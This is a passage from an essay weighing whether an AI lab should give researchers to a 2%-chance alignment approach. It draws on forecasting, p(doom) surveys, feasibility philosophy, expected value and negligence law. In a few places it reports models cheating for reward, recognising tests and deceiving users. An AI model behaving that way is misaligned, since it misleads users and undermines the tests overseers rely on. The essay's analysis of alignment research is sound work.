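Harford also describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasting testable by having forecasters tie each prediction to something measurable, set a deadline and wait. This is little use for forecasting human extinction, since nobody would be left to check the result. One response is to forecast smaller disasters, which can be observed and may reveal something about the larger ones. Tetlock is involved in one such project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters estimate the chances of disasters that start at a thousand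 deaths or a loss of a billion pounds.

A lab could do something similar for alignment by asking forecasters whether, within two years, researchers using L will find a flaw that colleagues have planted in a model. After many such questions, the lab could check whether events given a 10% chance had happened about a tenth of the time. Researchers already build "model organisms", which are models or test environments in which misalignment is easy to study.

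Forecasters who did well on these questions could still be wrong about final success, since an approach can pass every early test and then fail on the first superhuman system. If no catastrophe happens, people may never know whether L prevented one. The evidence on grant reviewers gives a reason to distrust fine distinctions, but it can't show how accurate anyone's estimate for L is, because alignment has no comparable record of finished projects with known results.

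Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see this as a reason to keep estimates of extinction risk out of policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they argue that such estimates don't come from a validated method, and that governments need better justification before they restrict people's freedom. They do not object to forecasting in general. Their argument has less force for a lab deciding how to use 20 researcher-years, because the lab has to use them on something, and putting them on L restricts nobody's freedom. If the lab refuses to estimate L's chance of success, it will still judge that chance implicitly, and others will find the judgment harder to criticise.

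### How far informed people disagree

Researchers seldom publish estimates of the chance that a particular approach will work, but many have published their "p(doom)", the probability they assign to AI causing a catastrophe. The two estimates are different but related, because someone who thinks alignment is easy will usually expect less risk and more success.

Estimates of the risk from AI vary widely. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom* reports a December 2024 survey in which researchers estimated the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment. A quarter of the answers were at or below 1%, the median was 10%, and a quarter were at or above 25%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports estimates of 99.99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. Hinton adds that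 all such estimates are wild guesses.

The estimates differ partly because forecasters were answering different questions. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) contrasts the 30.5% chance given by nine forecasters with the 0.38% given by a larger group, which included people with good forecasting records. The nine were estimating the chance that AI kills most of humanity by 2200, and the larger group the chance that it causes extinction by 2100. The eightyfold gap would probably be smaller if both had answered the same question, though it is hard to believe it would disappear.

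Individual researchers can also change their minds quickly. According to Transformer, in January 2026 Dalrymple cut his estimate of the chance of AI-caused human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. He confirms the 5–8% in a dialogue with Vals, *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* (written under his online name, davidad), and calls a risk of that size unacceptable.

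He explains why in another dialogue, Alfour and davidad, *Is there a natural abstraction of good*. He used to think that developers could easily build systems with great strategic ability and no moral understanding. AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games by playing against itself, seemed strong evidence for this. He now thinks that the most efficient way to develop strategic ability involves learning almost all human concepts, including moral ones, and that this makes it much easier to build a system that behaves well. He says that talking to language models restored his confidence, and admits that this will make some people suspicious.

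Gabriel Alfour, the other participant, objects that the models regularly lie to him and that their moral answers depend heavily on the prompt. He also thinks long conversations with an unreliable source gradually distort a person's judgment. Dalrymple agrees that models often try to deceive their users, but compares them to a student who has understood calculus and still makes mistakes in an exam. A commenter on Vendrov's post in *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform* doubted that anyone could have enough evidence to know that the good behaviour of current models would survive a change in how developers build AI. This seems to be the most important point of disagreement, because if future systems learn mainly from reward, Dalrymple's observations about models trained on human writing may not apply to them.

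Others have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same period. A commenter on *It's really difficult to get AIs to be dishonest or evil* thinks the past year has shown that misalignment is at least as hard a problem as before. Coding models cheated to obtain rewards, and models increasingly recognised when they were being tested, which makes test results harder to trust. In *The OpenAI Whistleblower Who Puts The Odds Of Human Extinction At Seventy*, gcoleman86 reports that Kokotajlo put the chance of catastrophe at 70% in a 2026 interview. The account is second-hand, and the figure includes near-extinction as well as extinction. Even so, it is roughly ten times Dalrymple's estimate, though both men have spent years on the problem.

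### Why the background risk matters

An approach with a low chance of success is less valuable when the background risk is lower. In the worked case, success with L would cut the risk of catastrophe by a fifth, from 10% to 8%. If success would cut any level of risk by a fifth, it would remove 9 percentage points from a risk of 45%, the middle of Dalrymple's old range. A 2% chance of success would then lower the expected risk by 0.18 points. At 6.5%, the middle of his new range, the same chance would lower it by only 0.026 points.

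Some researchers have acted on this reasoning. Adrià Garriga-Alonso told Transformer that he left his AI safety job because there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work, since he expects current strategies to be enough. But a lower risk does not always favour M over L. If the values of M and L shrink in the same proportion, their comparison stays the same, and the lab has more reason to consider work on other dangers. If the risk is lower because M will probably succeed, most of the remaining danger lies in the cases where M fails, so an approach that works in those cases could remove a larger share of it.

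A very high estimate of risk does not necessarily make a long shot valuable either. If Yampolskiy's 99.99% estimate includes the effect of everything people will try, he must expect nearly every approach, including L, to fail. A long shot is most attractive to someone who thinks the danger is serious and the outcome still depends on what people do. Transformer quotes Greenblatt, for instance, as writing that risk seems "very elastic to how much people try".

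### Problems that looked hopeless before someone solved them

Advocates of long shots often object that every unsolved problem looks hopeless until somebody solves it. In 1901, Wilbur Wright reportedly told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years, and the brothers flew two years later. If people so close to success can be that pessimistic, a researcher's feeling that L is hopeless may be weak evidence against it.

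But many problems looked hopeless because they were. Alchemists never found a chemical way to turn lead into gold, and inventors never built a perpetual motion machine. People remember the Wright brothers better than the many inventors whose aircraft never flew, so a list of famous surprises makes success look more common than it is.

Imagine 1,000 hard problems, of which researchers will solve 50 in time. Suppose that 90% of those 50 look hopeless beforehand, and so do 99% of the other 950. About 985 problems then look hopeless, and researchers will solve 45 of them, or 4.6%, which is only slightly below the 5% for all 1,000. The objection is therefore right that appearances prove little. But even if the lab discounts them, its estimate of the chance of success is still low, and it would need positive evidence for L to justify a higher estimate.

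### How precise an estimate can be

A figure can look much more precise than the judgment behind it. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* updates an estimate from a year earlier, which assigned probabilities to 11 claims and produced a risk of about 37.5%. This seemed far too high, so several corrections for bias were applied, which lowered it to 3.38%. The two decimal places mean very little if the corrections alone can change the answer by a factor of eleven.

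L's 2% is similarly sensitive to small changes in the step probabilities, which were 20%, 40% and 25%. Using 15%, 30% and 20% gives 0.9%, and using 25%, 50% and 30% gives nearly 4%. No figure differs from the original by more than ten percentage points, so hardly anyone could say with confidence which set is right.

A record of similar projects would help, but the record must be very long to tell small probabilities apart. If 20 comparable, independent projects each had a 20% chance of success, at least one would almost certainly succeed, whereas if each had a 1% chance, there would be only an 18% chance of any success. Twenty finished projects would usually be enough to tell 20% from 1%, but the lab would need about 800 to tell 2% from 1% with the usual statistical confidence. Arb Research's survey lists dozens of alignment approaches, most of them unfinished.

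A lab can therefore reasonably claim that one approach has about a 20% chance of success and another about 1%, if it has good reasons for such a large difference. It can hardly claim to know that L's chance is 2% and not 1%. This does not matter if the lab would make the same choice at either figure. But if the break-even probability, above which L is the better use of the researchers, lies between 1% and 2%, the estimate is too imprecise to settle the choice.

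## Whether a duty needs a reasonable likelihood of success

Under the reasonable-likelihood standard, people have a duty to do something only if they have a fair chance of succeeding. Approach L has a 2% chance of success, so it would fail most versions of the standard. The debate over this standard comes mainly from political philosophy, where some philosophers hold that justice cannot require what people are too unlikely to achieve. Most of their arguments concern duties to achieve an outcome, so they apply only partly to a duty to attempt research.

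### The case for a likelihood condition

Brennan and Southwood (2007), in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, argue that a person ought to do something only if it is feasible, which requires more than bare possibility. Someone with no medical training could perform successful brain surgery without violating any law of logic or physics, but it would be absurd to tell him that he ought to operate. They contrast their view with Kant's, on which a moral aim can be a duty as long as it is not demonstrably impossible.

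An action can be feasible even if it is unlikely to happen. Brennan and Southwood give the example of a father so lazy that he will almost certainly stay in bed on Saturday instead of watching his daughter's hockey game. His laziness does not excuse him, because he would get there if he tried. They therefore define feasibility as a reasonable probability of success conditional on trying. By this definition, a lab cannot escape a duty by pointing out that its managers will never approve the project, because feasibility depends on how likely the project would be to succeed if they did.

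In *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints*, Wiens objects that this definition leaves out obstacles that keep people from trying at all, even though many ordinary judgments of feasibility depend on them. For example, if investors would dismiss any director who moved staff to L, the lab might never make an attempt.

Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Non-ideal accessibility*, puts the likelihood condition into a formula. She proposes that "ought" implies something like "probably succeeding if you try". A state of affairs S is accessible to a person if and only if

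max P(S | A) > z,

where A is any action open to the person and z is a threshold. The maximum is there because the fair test is the person's best attempt. To find out whether someone can break a window, we should ask what would happen if she threw a rock at it. The probabilities are relative to the best available scientific evidence. This matters for research, because an approach may depend on a mathematical conjecture that is already either true or false, while the lab can only go by how well the evidence supports it.

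Lawford-Smith also holds that a result is not accessible to someone who has made her best attempt often enough and failed every time. This seems right for a professor who never finishes the book reviews he agrees to write. It suits research less well, since researchers who fail usually change their method before they try again.

Brennan and Southwood distinguish a duty that has dissolved from one that other considerations outweigh. They hold that only in the second case does the person owe a justification and an apology to those who suffer as a result. If L's low chance of success dissolves a lab's duty to pursue it, the lab owes nobody an explanation for ignoring L. If the duty remains but better uses of the lab's staff outweigh it, the lab should be able to say what those uses are.

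### Giving up and being unable

Wiens (2015), in *Motivational Limitations on the Demands of Justice*, argues that "ought implies reasonably likely", at least where people lack the motivation to succeed. He starts from the philosopher David Estlund's analysis of ability, on which a person can do something if and only if she would tend to succeed if she tried and didn't give up. Wiens asks what counts as trying. Danny starts a book and drops it after a week because he can't be bothered. Claudia works on hers for a year before giving up in despair, and does the same with several later books. Wiens thinks Danny may well be able to write a book but Claudia is not, because her sincere attempts keep failing. He then reads "tend to succeed" as "be sufficiently likely to succeed". It follows that people have a duty only if they are likely enough to find the motivation it requires. He leaves open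 how likely they must be.

In *Reply to Wiens*, Estlund (2015) argues that giving up is not the same as being unable, even after a long and serious effort. In one of his examples, Janna correctly believes that she must keep her money out of companies in apartheid South Africa. She forgoes tens of thousands of dollars before she gives in and invests. On Wiens's account, if this keeps happening, she is unable to refrain from investing and so has no duty to refrain, which Estlund finds implausible. He adds that if people tended to give in to cruel impulses after earnest resistance, Wiens's account would imply that justice does not forbid cruelty.

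Estlund seems to be right about these cases, and industry has similar ones. A lab that abandons an expensive safety project after a year of commercial pressure is much more like Janna than like someone who lacks an ability, and the fact that it was always likely to give in does not excuse it.

But L is unlikely to work for a different reason. The problem may be too hard even for people who never give up. Estlund's reply helps less here. According to Wiens, Estlund argues in another paper that the truth about justice does not depend on how likely people are to achieve it. Yet under the analysis of ability that Estlund accepts for the sake of argument, a person is able to do something only if persistent effort would tend to succeed. Wiens recalls Estlund's example that someone who once draws the jack of hearts from a shuffled deck has not shown that she has the ability to do it. Her chance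 is 1 in 52, or about 1.9%, which is almost exactly L's. By this analysis, a lab is not able to make L work, however determined it is, so it has no duty to make L work.

### Why a duty to try can remain

Suppose a kidnapper will release a hostage if a bystander draws the jack of hearts from a deck on her first try. Surely she has a duty to draw a card, even though she has no duty to draw the jack.

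Lawford-Smith's formula gives the same result, because it tests the probability of whatever the duty requires. That probability is 2% if the duty is to obtain a working method from L, but close to 100% if the duty is to give L 20 researcher-years of competent work, since a lab that decides to do this will almost certainly manage it. She warns that the test becomes empty if the action and the result are the same thing, as when someone asks how likely a professor is to write a review given that he writes it. The lab's test is easy to pass but not empty, because managers could approve the work and the staff could still leave.

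Brennan and Southwood, Lawford-Smith, and Wiens therefore give reasons to doubt that a lab has a duty to succeed with L. To excuse the lab from trying, a defender of the reasonable-likelihood standard must also claim that a duty to try can arise only from a duty to succeed. Gardner's account of trying gives this claim some support, since he holds that the reason to try often derives from the reason to succeed. But a person can have a reason to succeed without having a duty to, as the bystander does. A duty to try can also arise from another duty, such as the duty to take care not to endanger others, which a lab can fulfil even if its research fails.

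The bystander's duty is obvious largely because she loses nothing by drawing a card. If she had to give up a year's work for one draw, or if a second hostage would die while she was drawing, many people would hesitate, even though the probability would still be 1 in 52. None of the likelihood conditions takes into account what would be lost by making the attempt.

### Hard limits and matters of degree

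In *Political Feasibility*, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith take a middle position, which Silva (2019) sets out and defends in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*. They distinguish hard constraints from soft ones. Hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and nature, rule an outcome out completely. Soft constraints, such as economic circumstances, institutions and other people's motives, only make an outcome less likely, and people can sometimes overcome them. Whether an outcome is ruled out and how likely it is both depend on the time in question. Someone who knows no Portuguese cannot speak it fluently today, but may be able to after taking classes.

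An impossibility theorem that applied to L would be a hard constraint. A shortage of computing power or other labs' reluctance to adopt the method would usually be a soft one. L's 2% chance of success reflects both kinds of constraint, because there is an 80% chance that its main assumption is false, and if it is, no amount of money or goodwill would make L work. The lab will not know which kind of constraint it faces until somebody tests the assumption.

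In another paper, *Understanding Political Feasibility* (2012), Lawford-Smith sets no probability threshold for feasibility. She counts an outcome as feasible if someone can take an action with any chance above zero of bringing it about. Degrees of feasibility then help people rank the options. She treats whether an option is worth pursuing as a separate question. If the only people who could pick a vineyard's grapes live several countries away, flying them in is feasible but may not be worth the money.

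This view is about succeeding, but it helps a lab decide what to try, because choosing between L and M requires knowing how likely each is to work. The lab cannot tell from this view alone when it has a duty, because thousands of projects besides L are also feasible.

Silva also discusses Wiens's objection that resources are finite, so two outcomes can each be feasible alone but not together. Silva replies that people should assess one outcome at a time, and consider combinations only when they decide what someone ought to do all things considered. To judge whether someone can bake a chocolate cake on Sunday, for example, nobody first asks whether she could also make every other dish she likes. For a lab with 20 researcher-years, considering combinations matters most. The lab has enough time for L or the extra research on M, but not both, so a duty to do both would require something it cannot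 do.

### The success condition in war

Just war theory, which concerns when war is morally justified, usually requires a war to have a reasonable prospect of success. The Catechism of the Catholic Church, for example, requires "serious prospects of success". The condition protects people from being killed, injured or driven from their homes in a war that cannot achieve its aim. It limits when a government is permitted to fight, which is a different question from when it has a duty to fight.

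Failed research seldom does this kind of harm. If L fails, the lab has usually lost some researcher-years and may have learned why the idea does not work. The comparison is closer when the attempt endangers people, as when researchers must build a dangerous system to find out whether L can control it. In that case, the lab should want good odds before it starts.

Even in war, the condition is controversial. In 1943, Jewish fighters in the Warsaw Ghetto rose against German forces with almost no hope of a military victory, and few people think they did wrong. A defender of the condition can say that the fighters had another aim, such as resisting with dignity, and achieved it. This may well be true, but then whether an attempt has a reasonable chance of success depends on what we take its aim to be.

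### Futile treatment in medicine

Doctors call a treatment futile when it is so unlikely to benefit a patient that they need not provide it. In *Medical Futility* (1990), Lawrence Schneiderman, Nancy Jecker and Albert Jonsen proposed that doctors regard a treatment as futile if it was useless in the last 100 cases, a cut-off of about one success in a hundred. The test protects patients from burdensome treatment that will not help them, and doctors from having to give it because a patient's family insists. Unlike the condition on war, the test limits a duty, so it is the better comparison for a lab.

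L's 2% chance of success is just above the cut-off. But a hundred consecutive failures don't prove that a treatment falls below the cut-off, because one that works 2% of the time would still fail that many times in a row about 13% of the time. Doctors can at least count the outcomes of a hundred similar patients, while nobody has tried L a hundred times or ever will.

The purpose of the cut-off differs too. Doctors withhold a futile treatment because they believe it would do the patient no good, whereas a hospital that gives its last intensive-care bed to someone with a better chance is rationing. If the bed would otherwise stand empty and the treatment were painless, a 1% chance of saving the patient might be well worth taking. A lab that rejects L because its researchers would prevent more harm on M is also rationing. It has to compare the two uses of their time, which it cannot do with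 a fixed cut-off.

### Where to set the threshold

Brennan and Southwood require a "reasonable" probability of success, and Wiens requires that success be "likely enough", but none of them gives a figure. Lawford-Smith considers a 50% threshold for all cases but prefers one that varies. A 50% threshold would exclude both L and ARC's plan, which has a roughly 10% chance. A 5% threshold would exclude only L, and a 1% threshold would exclude neither. Nobody in this debate argues for one of these figures over the others.

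Wherever the threshold is, a tiny difference in probability can create or remove a duty. Lawford-Smith admits that it is hard to explain why a result with a 50% chance should be accessible and one with a slightly lower chance should not. For long shots, this is also a practical problem. If the threshold were 1.5%, a lab that put L's chance at 2% would have a duty and a lab that put it at 1% would not, although neither could have evidence good enough to tell the two figures apart.

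The Warsaw problem also arises here. L has a 2% chance of yielding a working method in time, but it might have a 90% chance of showing whether its main assumption is true. An advocate could count finding this out as success, and L would then pass almost any threshold. If a critic instead defined success as preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, L's chance of success would be well below 2%.

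A threshold may still be useful for deciding which options get attention. Lawford-Smith's *Understanding Political Feasibility* suggests that people can weigh rough judgments of feasibility against rough judgments of value when they have no time for a full calculation. Southwood's later *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness* ties feasibility to whether an option is worth deliberating about. Similarly, a lab that receives hundreds of proposals could reasonably set aside those with almost no chance without studying each in detail, though this would not settle what the lab owes to anyone.

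### Whether the threshold should fall as the stakes rise

Lawford-Smith imagines that a blackmailer will torture and kill her four closest friends unless she runs the whole of tomorrow's marathon. In a second version, her colleagues will give $1,000 to charity if she finishes. In both, she has a 40% chance of finishing if she tries. She suggests that a duty to run requires at least a 20% chance of success when her friends' lives are at stake, and at least 80% when only the donation is. She therefore has a duty to run for her friends but not for the charity.

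She recognises that this looks circular. The threshold was supposed to help determine what people ought to do, but now they must know what matters morally before they can set it. She answers that "accessible" has stronger and weaker senses. When little is at stake, people want to know whether there is a reasonable chance of success, but when a lot is at stake, they want to know whether there is some chance, perhaps any chance at all. For example, jumping from the third floor is not normally a way to leave a building, but it may be if the building is on fire.

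This answers the charge of circularity but creates a problem for anyone who wants the threshold to exclude long shots. Suppose the threshold is 20% for four lives and falls in proportion as the number of lives rises. For 400 lives it is 0.2%, and for four million it is 0.00002%. If a catastrophe could kill millions of people, L passes easily, and so does nearly every idea that nobody has refuted. The standard then works much like the impossibility standard. Whether an approach passes depends on its probability of success multiplied by the number of lives at stake, so anyone who adopts a sliding threshold has accepted most of the expected-value standard.

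A fixed threshold avoids this, but a 50% threshold would imply that Lawford-Smith has no duty to her friends to attempt the marathon. She mentions that people push themselves harder when more is at stake, which might raise their chance of success above a fixed threshold. A runner who keeps going until she collapses is more likely to finish than one who stops at moderate exhaustion. A lab could similarly give L 200 researcher-years instead of 20. But extra effort cannot make a false assumption true, so if L's main assumption has a 20% chance of being true, no amount of work will raise L's chance of success above 20%.

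Higher stakes also do not help in choosing between L and M. Both aim to prevent the same catastrophe, so a lower threshold makes it easier for either to qualify but gives no reason to assign researchers to one over the other.

### Counting fifty approaches

If a duty requires a 50% chance of success, or even 5%, a lab has no duty to pursue any of fifty independent approaches that each have a 2% chance, although together they have a 64% chance of at least one success (1 minus 0.98 to the 50th power). Applying the threshold to each approach separately therefore leaves no one with a duty to pursue a programme that would probably succeed.

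A defender of the threshold could apply it to the whole programme instead, but whether there is a duty would then depend on where people draw the programme's boundaries. Thirty-four independent approaches, each with a 2% chance of success, have a 49.7% chance of producing at least one success, and thirty-five have a 50.7% chance. With a threshold of 50%, adding the thirty-fifth approach would make the whole programme mandatory. Someone who wanted to avoid the duty could divide the programme into smaller ones that each fell below the threshold.

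The 64% also depends on the approaches succeeding or failing independently. Suppose instead that all fifty share one assumption and are independent only if it is true. Each still has a 2% chance overall.

| Chance that the shared assumption is true | Chance that each approach works if it is | Chance that at least one of fifty works |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 64% |
| 50% | 4% | 44% |
| 20% | 10% | 20% |
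| 4% | 50% | 4% |

In the bottom row, a single approach has a 2% chance of success, and the other forty-nine add only two percentage points. In the third row, the assumption is as doubtful as L's, and the chance that at least one of the fifty approaches succeeds can't exceed the chance that the assumption is true. Spreading the work over different assumptions helps a great deal. If the fifty approaches fell into five groups of ten, each with its own independent assumption that had a 20% chance of being true, the chance of at least one success would rise from 20% to 50%.

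Wiens's refinement of his own view runs into the same issue. To decide whether Claudia can write a book, he considers all the possible worlds in which she makes repeated attempts. He is willing to call her able if she finishes one book in every 25 attempts in 75% of these worlds, but not if she finishes 15 in every 25 in 5% of them and none in the rest. Assuming that in the first case she also finishes none in the remaining worlds, her average success rate is 3% per attempt in both cases, but in the second her successes are concentrated in a few worlds. Wiens therefore judges a whole series of attempts. By this method, fifty independent attempts could pass together even though each is very unlikely to succeed.

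One writer is clearly responsible for a series of their own attempts, but there may be no single agent responsible for fifty research projects. In *Understanding Political Feasibility*, Lawford-Smith counts a group as an agent only if its members have a way of making decisions together, as a fruit-pickers' union does. A large public funder could decide to back all fifty approaches. Fifty separate labs, each with enough staff for only one approach, have no way to make that decision together unless they set one up. Each lab could correctly report that its own project had only a 2% chance of success, but if they all declined for that reason, they would give up a 64% chance that at least one project would succeed.

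## Weighing a small chance by its expected value

The expected-value standard sets no minimum chance of success. A 2% chance counts for twice as much as a 1% chance of the same result, and whether it is enough depends on what success would achieve and what else the lab could do with the same people.

### The calculation for L and M

Suppose an approach has a probability p of working, and success would lower the risk of catastrophe from r₀ to r₁. The expected reduction in risk is

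p × (r₀ − r₁).

The expected reduction in risk from approach L, the unlikely option in the worked case, is 0.02 × (10% − 8%), or 0.04 percentage points. Spending the same 20 researcher-years on M, the lab's main approach, would reduce the risk by 0.03 points. L is therefore slightly better, provided the attempt itself does no harm.

If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, L would save 3.2 million lives in expectation and M would save 2.4 million. These figures are averages over many imagined repetitions of the choice, but the lab chooses only once, and the work will probably save nobody.

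This is as true of M as of L. The extra work has about a 1 in 3,300 chance of preventing the catastrophe with M (0.03 percentage points) and a 1 in 2,500 chance with L (0.04 percentage points). The total risk would be 9.97% with M and 9.96% with L, so caution is no reason to choose M, even though managers may think of M as steady progress and L as a gamble.

The break-even probability is the value of M divided by what success with L would achieve, which is 0.03/2, or 1.5%.

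| Chance that L works | Expected reduction from L | Better option |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.01 points | M |
| 1% | 0.02 points | M |
| 1.5% | 0.03 points | Equal |
| 2% | 0.04 points | L |
| 4% | 0.08 points | L |

The lab's estimate of 2% is too close to the break-even point to settle the choice. The result is just as sensitive to the other inputs. If success with L would lower the risk only to 8.5%, the two options would be equal even at a 2% chance of success.

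The lab can still use an uncertain estimate. Suppose it thinks L's chance is equally likely to be 1% or 3%. L would be 0.01 points worse than M in the first case and 0.03 points better in the second, so on average L would be 0.01 points better. That gives the lab a reason to lean towards L, or at least to pay for a small test. But another lab with the same evidence could reasonably put the average at 1.4% and choose M, and it would be hard to accuse that lab of doing wrong.

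An accusation would be easier to defend if the gap were larger than any reasonable error. If success with L would lower the risk from 10% to 2%, the break-even probability would be under 0.4%. A lab that accepted that L had anywhere near a 2% chance of success would then need a very good explanation for choosing M.

### Testing a published calculation

People outside the labs use the same kind of arithmetic to decide where to give money. *Optimism, AI risk, and EA blind spots*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out an argument for funding work on AI risk:

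| Premise | Figure |
|---|---|
| AI destroys the world or removes all humans from it | at least 6% |
| Some interventions would reduce that risk | by at least a tenth, such as from 6% to 5.4% |
| People can identify these interventions | at least 10% |
| People succeed in carrying them out, once identified | at least 10% |
| Deaths if the world ends | 8 billion |

Multiplying these gives 480,000 lives saved in expectation. The post assumes that the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, saves a life for about $4,000. By that standard, the AI plan is worth funding if it costs less than $1.92 billion. The author, who edits AI safety research, still thinks the argument is too optimistic and gives to the malaria charity.

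The 6% is based on estimates of around 3% by the philosopher William MacAskill and 7% by the researcher Katja Grace, so "at least 6%" is near the top of the author's range. At 3%, the plan would save 240,000 lives.

The second premise is easy to accept because it only requires that a useful intervention exists, whether or not anybody can find it. But the figure of one tenth has little support. The author first used one hundredth, and changed it while correcting the arithmetic after a reader's comment.

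The author thinks the 10% chance of identifying an intervention is much too high, because perfect alignment may be impossible, engineering ideas rarely work the first time, and slowing a profitable technology is very hard. A commenter replies that people need only prevent the worst kinds of unintended behaviour, and that gradual progress and failsafes could give them more than one attempt. The commenter seems right about what counts as success, but it is much less clear how many attempts people will get, since that depends on how suddenly AI systems become dangerous.

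For the fourth premise, the author argues that a solution would have to be acceptable to every major government and technology company. The commenter replies that governments often enforce regulations that some companies oppose, and that agreement among fewer people on a narrower goal might help. The commenter also notices that the author lowers both the third and fourth figures for the same two reasons, commercial pressure and the lack of a second attempt, which makes the product too low.

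Another commenter objects to the author's view that things have a 94% chance of going well without any intervention, but that people have almost no chance of solving the problem if there is one. The commenter argues that few problems are either trivial or nearly impossible. The author replies that a chance of 1 in 10,000 feels about right, and then that 1 in 1,000, the product of the table's last three percentages, seems about as plausible. At 1 in 10,000, the plan would save 48,000 lives and be worth only $192 million.

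Whatever percentages it uses, the argument gives only the most that the plan could be worth, and doesn't show how the chance of success changes with the money spent. If other people were already funding similar work, $1.92 billion might raise the chance in the fourth premise only from 9% to 10%. It would then save an expected 48,000 lives at $40,000 each, ten times the price of saving a life with bed nets. The figures for L and M don't have this problem because both describe what the next 20 researcher-years would add.

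### How an expected benefit becomes an obligation

A donor who chooses bed nets over AI research wrongs nobody, even if the research has the higher expected value. An expected benefit is not enough on its own to create a duty. American and British courts have developed different rules for when it does create one for people whose activities endanger others.

The American rule comes from Judge Learned Hand's (1947) opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*. In January 1944, a barge carrying flour broke loose in New York Harbor after a tug's crew had adjusted its lines. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge, and the barge later sank. Its attendant had been away for 21 hours without an excuse. If he had been aboard, he would have found the leak, and tugs with pumps could have kept the barge afloat.

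Hand wrote that the owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge breaks away, the seriousness of the resulting injury and the burden of adequate precautions. The owner is liable if

burden < probability × loss.

The court held that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours in such a busy harbour, so the owner had to bear part of the loss.

The attendant could not have stopped the barge from breaking loose, because the tug's crew would have ignored his protests. Hand therefore considered only the damage from the sinking, which the attendant could have prevented. By the same reasoning, the benefit to weigh against the burden of L is the 0.04 percentage points of risk it would remove, not the whole 10% risk. With 8 billion lives at stake, that reduction would prevent 3.2 million expected deaths, out of the 800 million that the whole risk represents.

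Suppose a researcher-year costs $1 million, including computing power. L would then cost $20 million, or about $6 for each life saved in expectation. Even if its chance of success were a thousand times lower, the cost would be about $6,000 per life. If money is the only burden, L easily passes, but so do M and almost any other approach with a realistic chance of working. If the lab cannot hire more people, the burden also includes what L's researchers would have achieved on M. L then passes by only 0.01 points, and fails if its chance of success is below 1.5%.

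British law favours safety more strongly. Employers must reduce many risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949) concerned whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal held that an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

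The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator for workplace safety, explains in *ALARP "at a glance"* that this differs from balancing costs and benefits, because a precaution can be required even when it costs more than it is worth. Spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously would not. There is no fixed formula for the cases in between. As a rule of thumb, HSE's nuclear inspectors start from a submission to a 1987 inquiry, which allowed costs of up to three times the benefits for risks to workers. For risks to the public, the factor was two when the risk was low and ten when it was high.

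In British law, section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* also requires an accused employer to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. Harold Walker, then a minister, defended this in the UK Parliament by arguing that defendants will already have considered, as part of their duty, how they could protect people. HSE does not take a firm's ability to pay into account when judging what is reasonably practicable.

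This is close to what Gardner means by a mandatory reason, which rules out acting on some of the considerations against it. Under the British rule, cost still matters but has less weight than safety, and the employer's financial position doesn't count. Pursuing an expected benefit becomes obligatory because the employer is creating the danger, so it may not give its own convenience the same weight as other people's lives. An AI lab that trains dangerous systems is in a similar position.

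The extra weight for safety doesn't help the lab choose between L and M, because choosing either one means giving up a safety benefit. Suppose L had only a 0.2% chance of working. Choosing it would then reduce the risk by 0.004 points but give up a reduction of 0.03 points from M, which is 7.5 times as large. If the lab multiplied L's benefit by ten, it would have to choose L even though M would protect people better. When a precaution moves some of a hazard onto other people, as when a fan blows fumes from a workshop into the street, HSE avoids a similar mistake by subtracting the added risk from the benefit before comparing the benefit with the cost. The lab should likewise subtract M's 0.03 points from what L would achieve, and give extra weight only to what remains.

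The British rule matters more if the lab could afford both L and M. According to HSE, an employer with several reasonable options should adopt the one, or the combination, that leaves the least risk. If the lab hired another 20 researchers so it could pursue both, and their benefits were additive, the risk would fall to 9.93%. A lab that says it has only 20 researcher-years for L and M would therefore have to justify that limit. It could do so by pointing to a shortage of qualified people, but not to a preference for spending the money on marketing.

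These rules have limits when applied to research. SHP, a health and safety magazine, points out that the *Edwards* case was a personal-injury claim, not a criminal case, and that it was decided before the 1974 Act. HSE warns that employers need not take every possible precaution, however theoretical. People know that a barge attendant can notice a leak, while nobody knows whether L will ever produce a usable method. But HSE also says that where a new technology has no established good practice, employers should compare the risk with the sacrifice directly. The novelty of alignment research therefore doesn't excuse a lab from making the comparison.

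AI labs already have some duties of this kind. Lawfare explains that American law requires developers to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage property, a duty they owe to everyone they foreseeably put at risk. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence as the main basis for holding developers liable, but warns that liability may discourage them from investigating and disclosing new risks. For instance, work on L might reveal a flaw in M that injured people could later use as evidence. A rule that punished labs for risks they knew about but not for risks they had avoided learning about would make long shots less attractive. Partly for this reason, he wants regulators or independent experts to check that developers investigate risks properly.

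### Pascal's mugging

Expected value seems to justify too much when the chance is tiny and the prize is enormous. Nick Bostrom (2009) illustrates this in *Pascal's Mugging*, a dialogue based on an idea of Eliezer Yudkowsky's. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with far more than it contains. Pascal is almost certain that the mugger is lying, but he gives the promise a small, definite probability. The mugger then raises the reward until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

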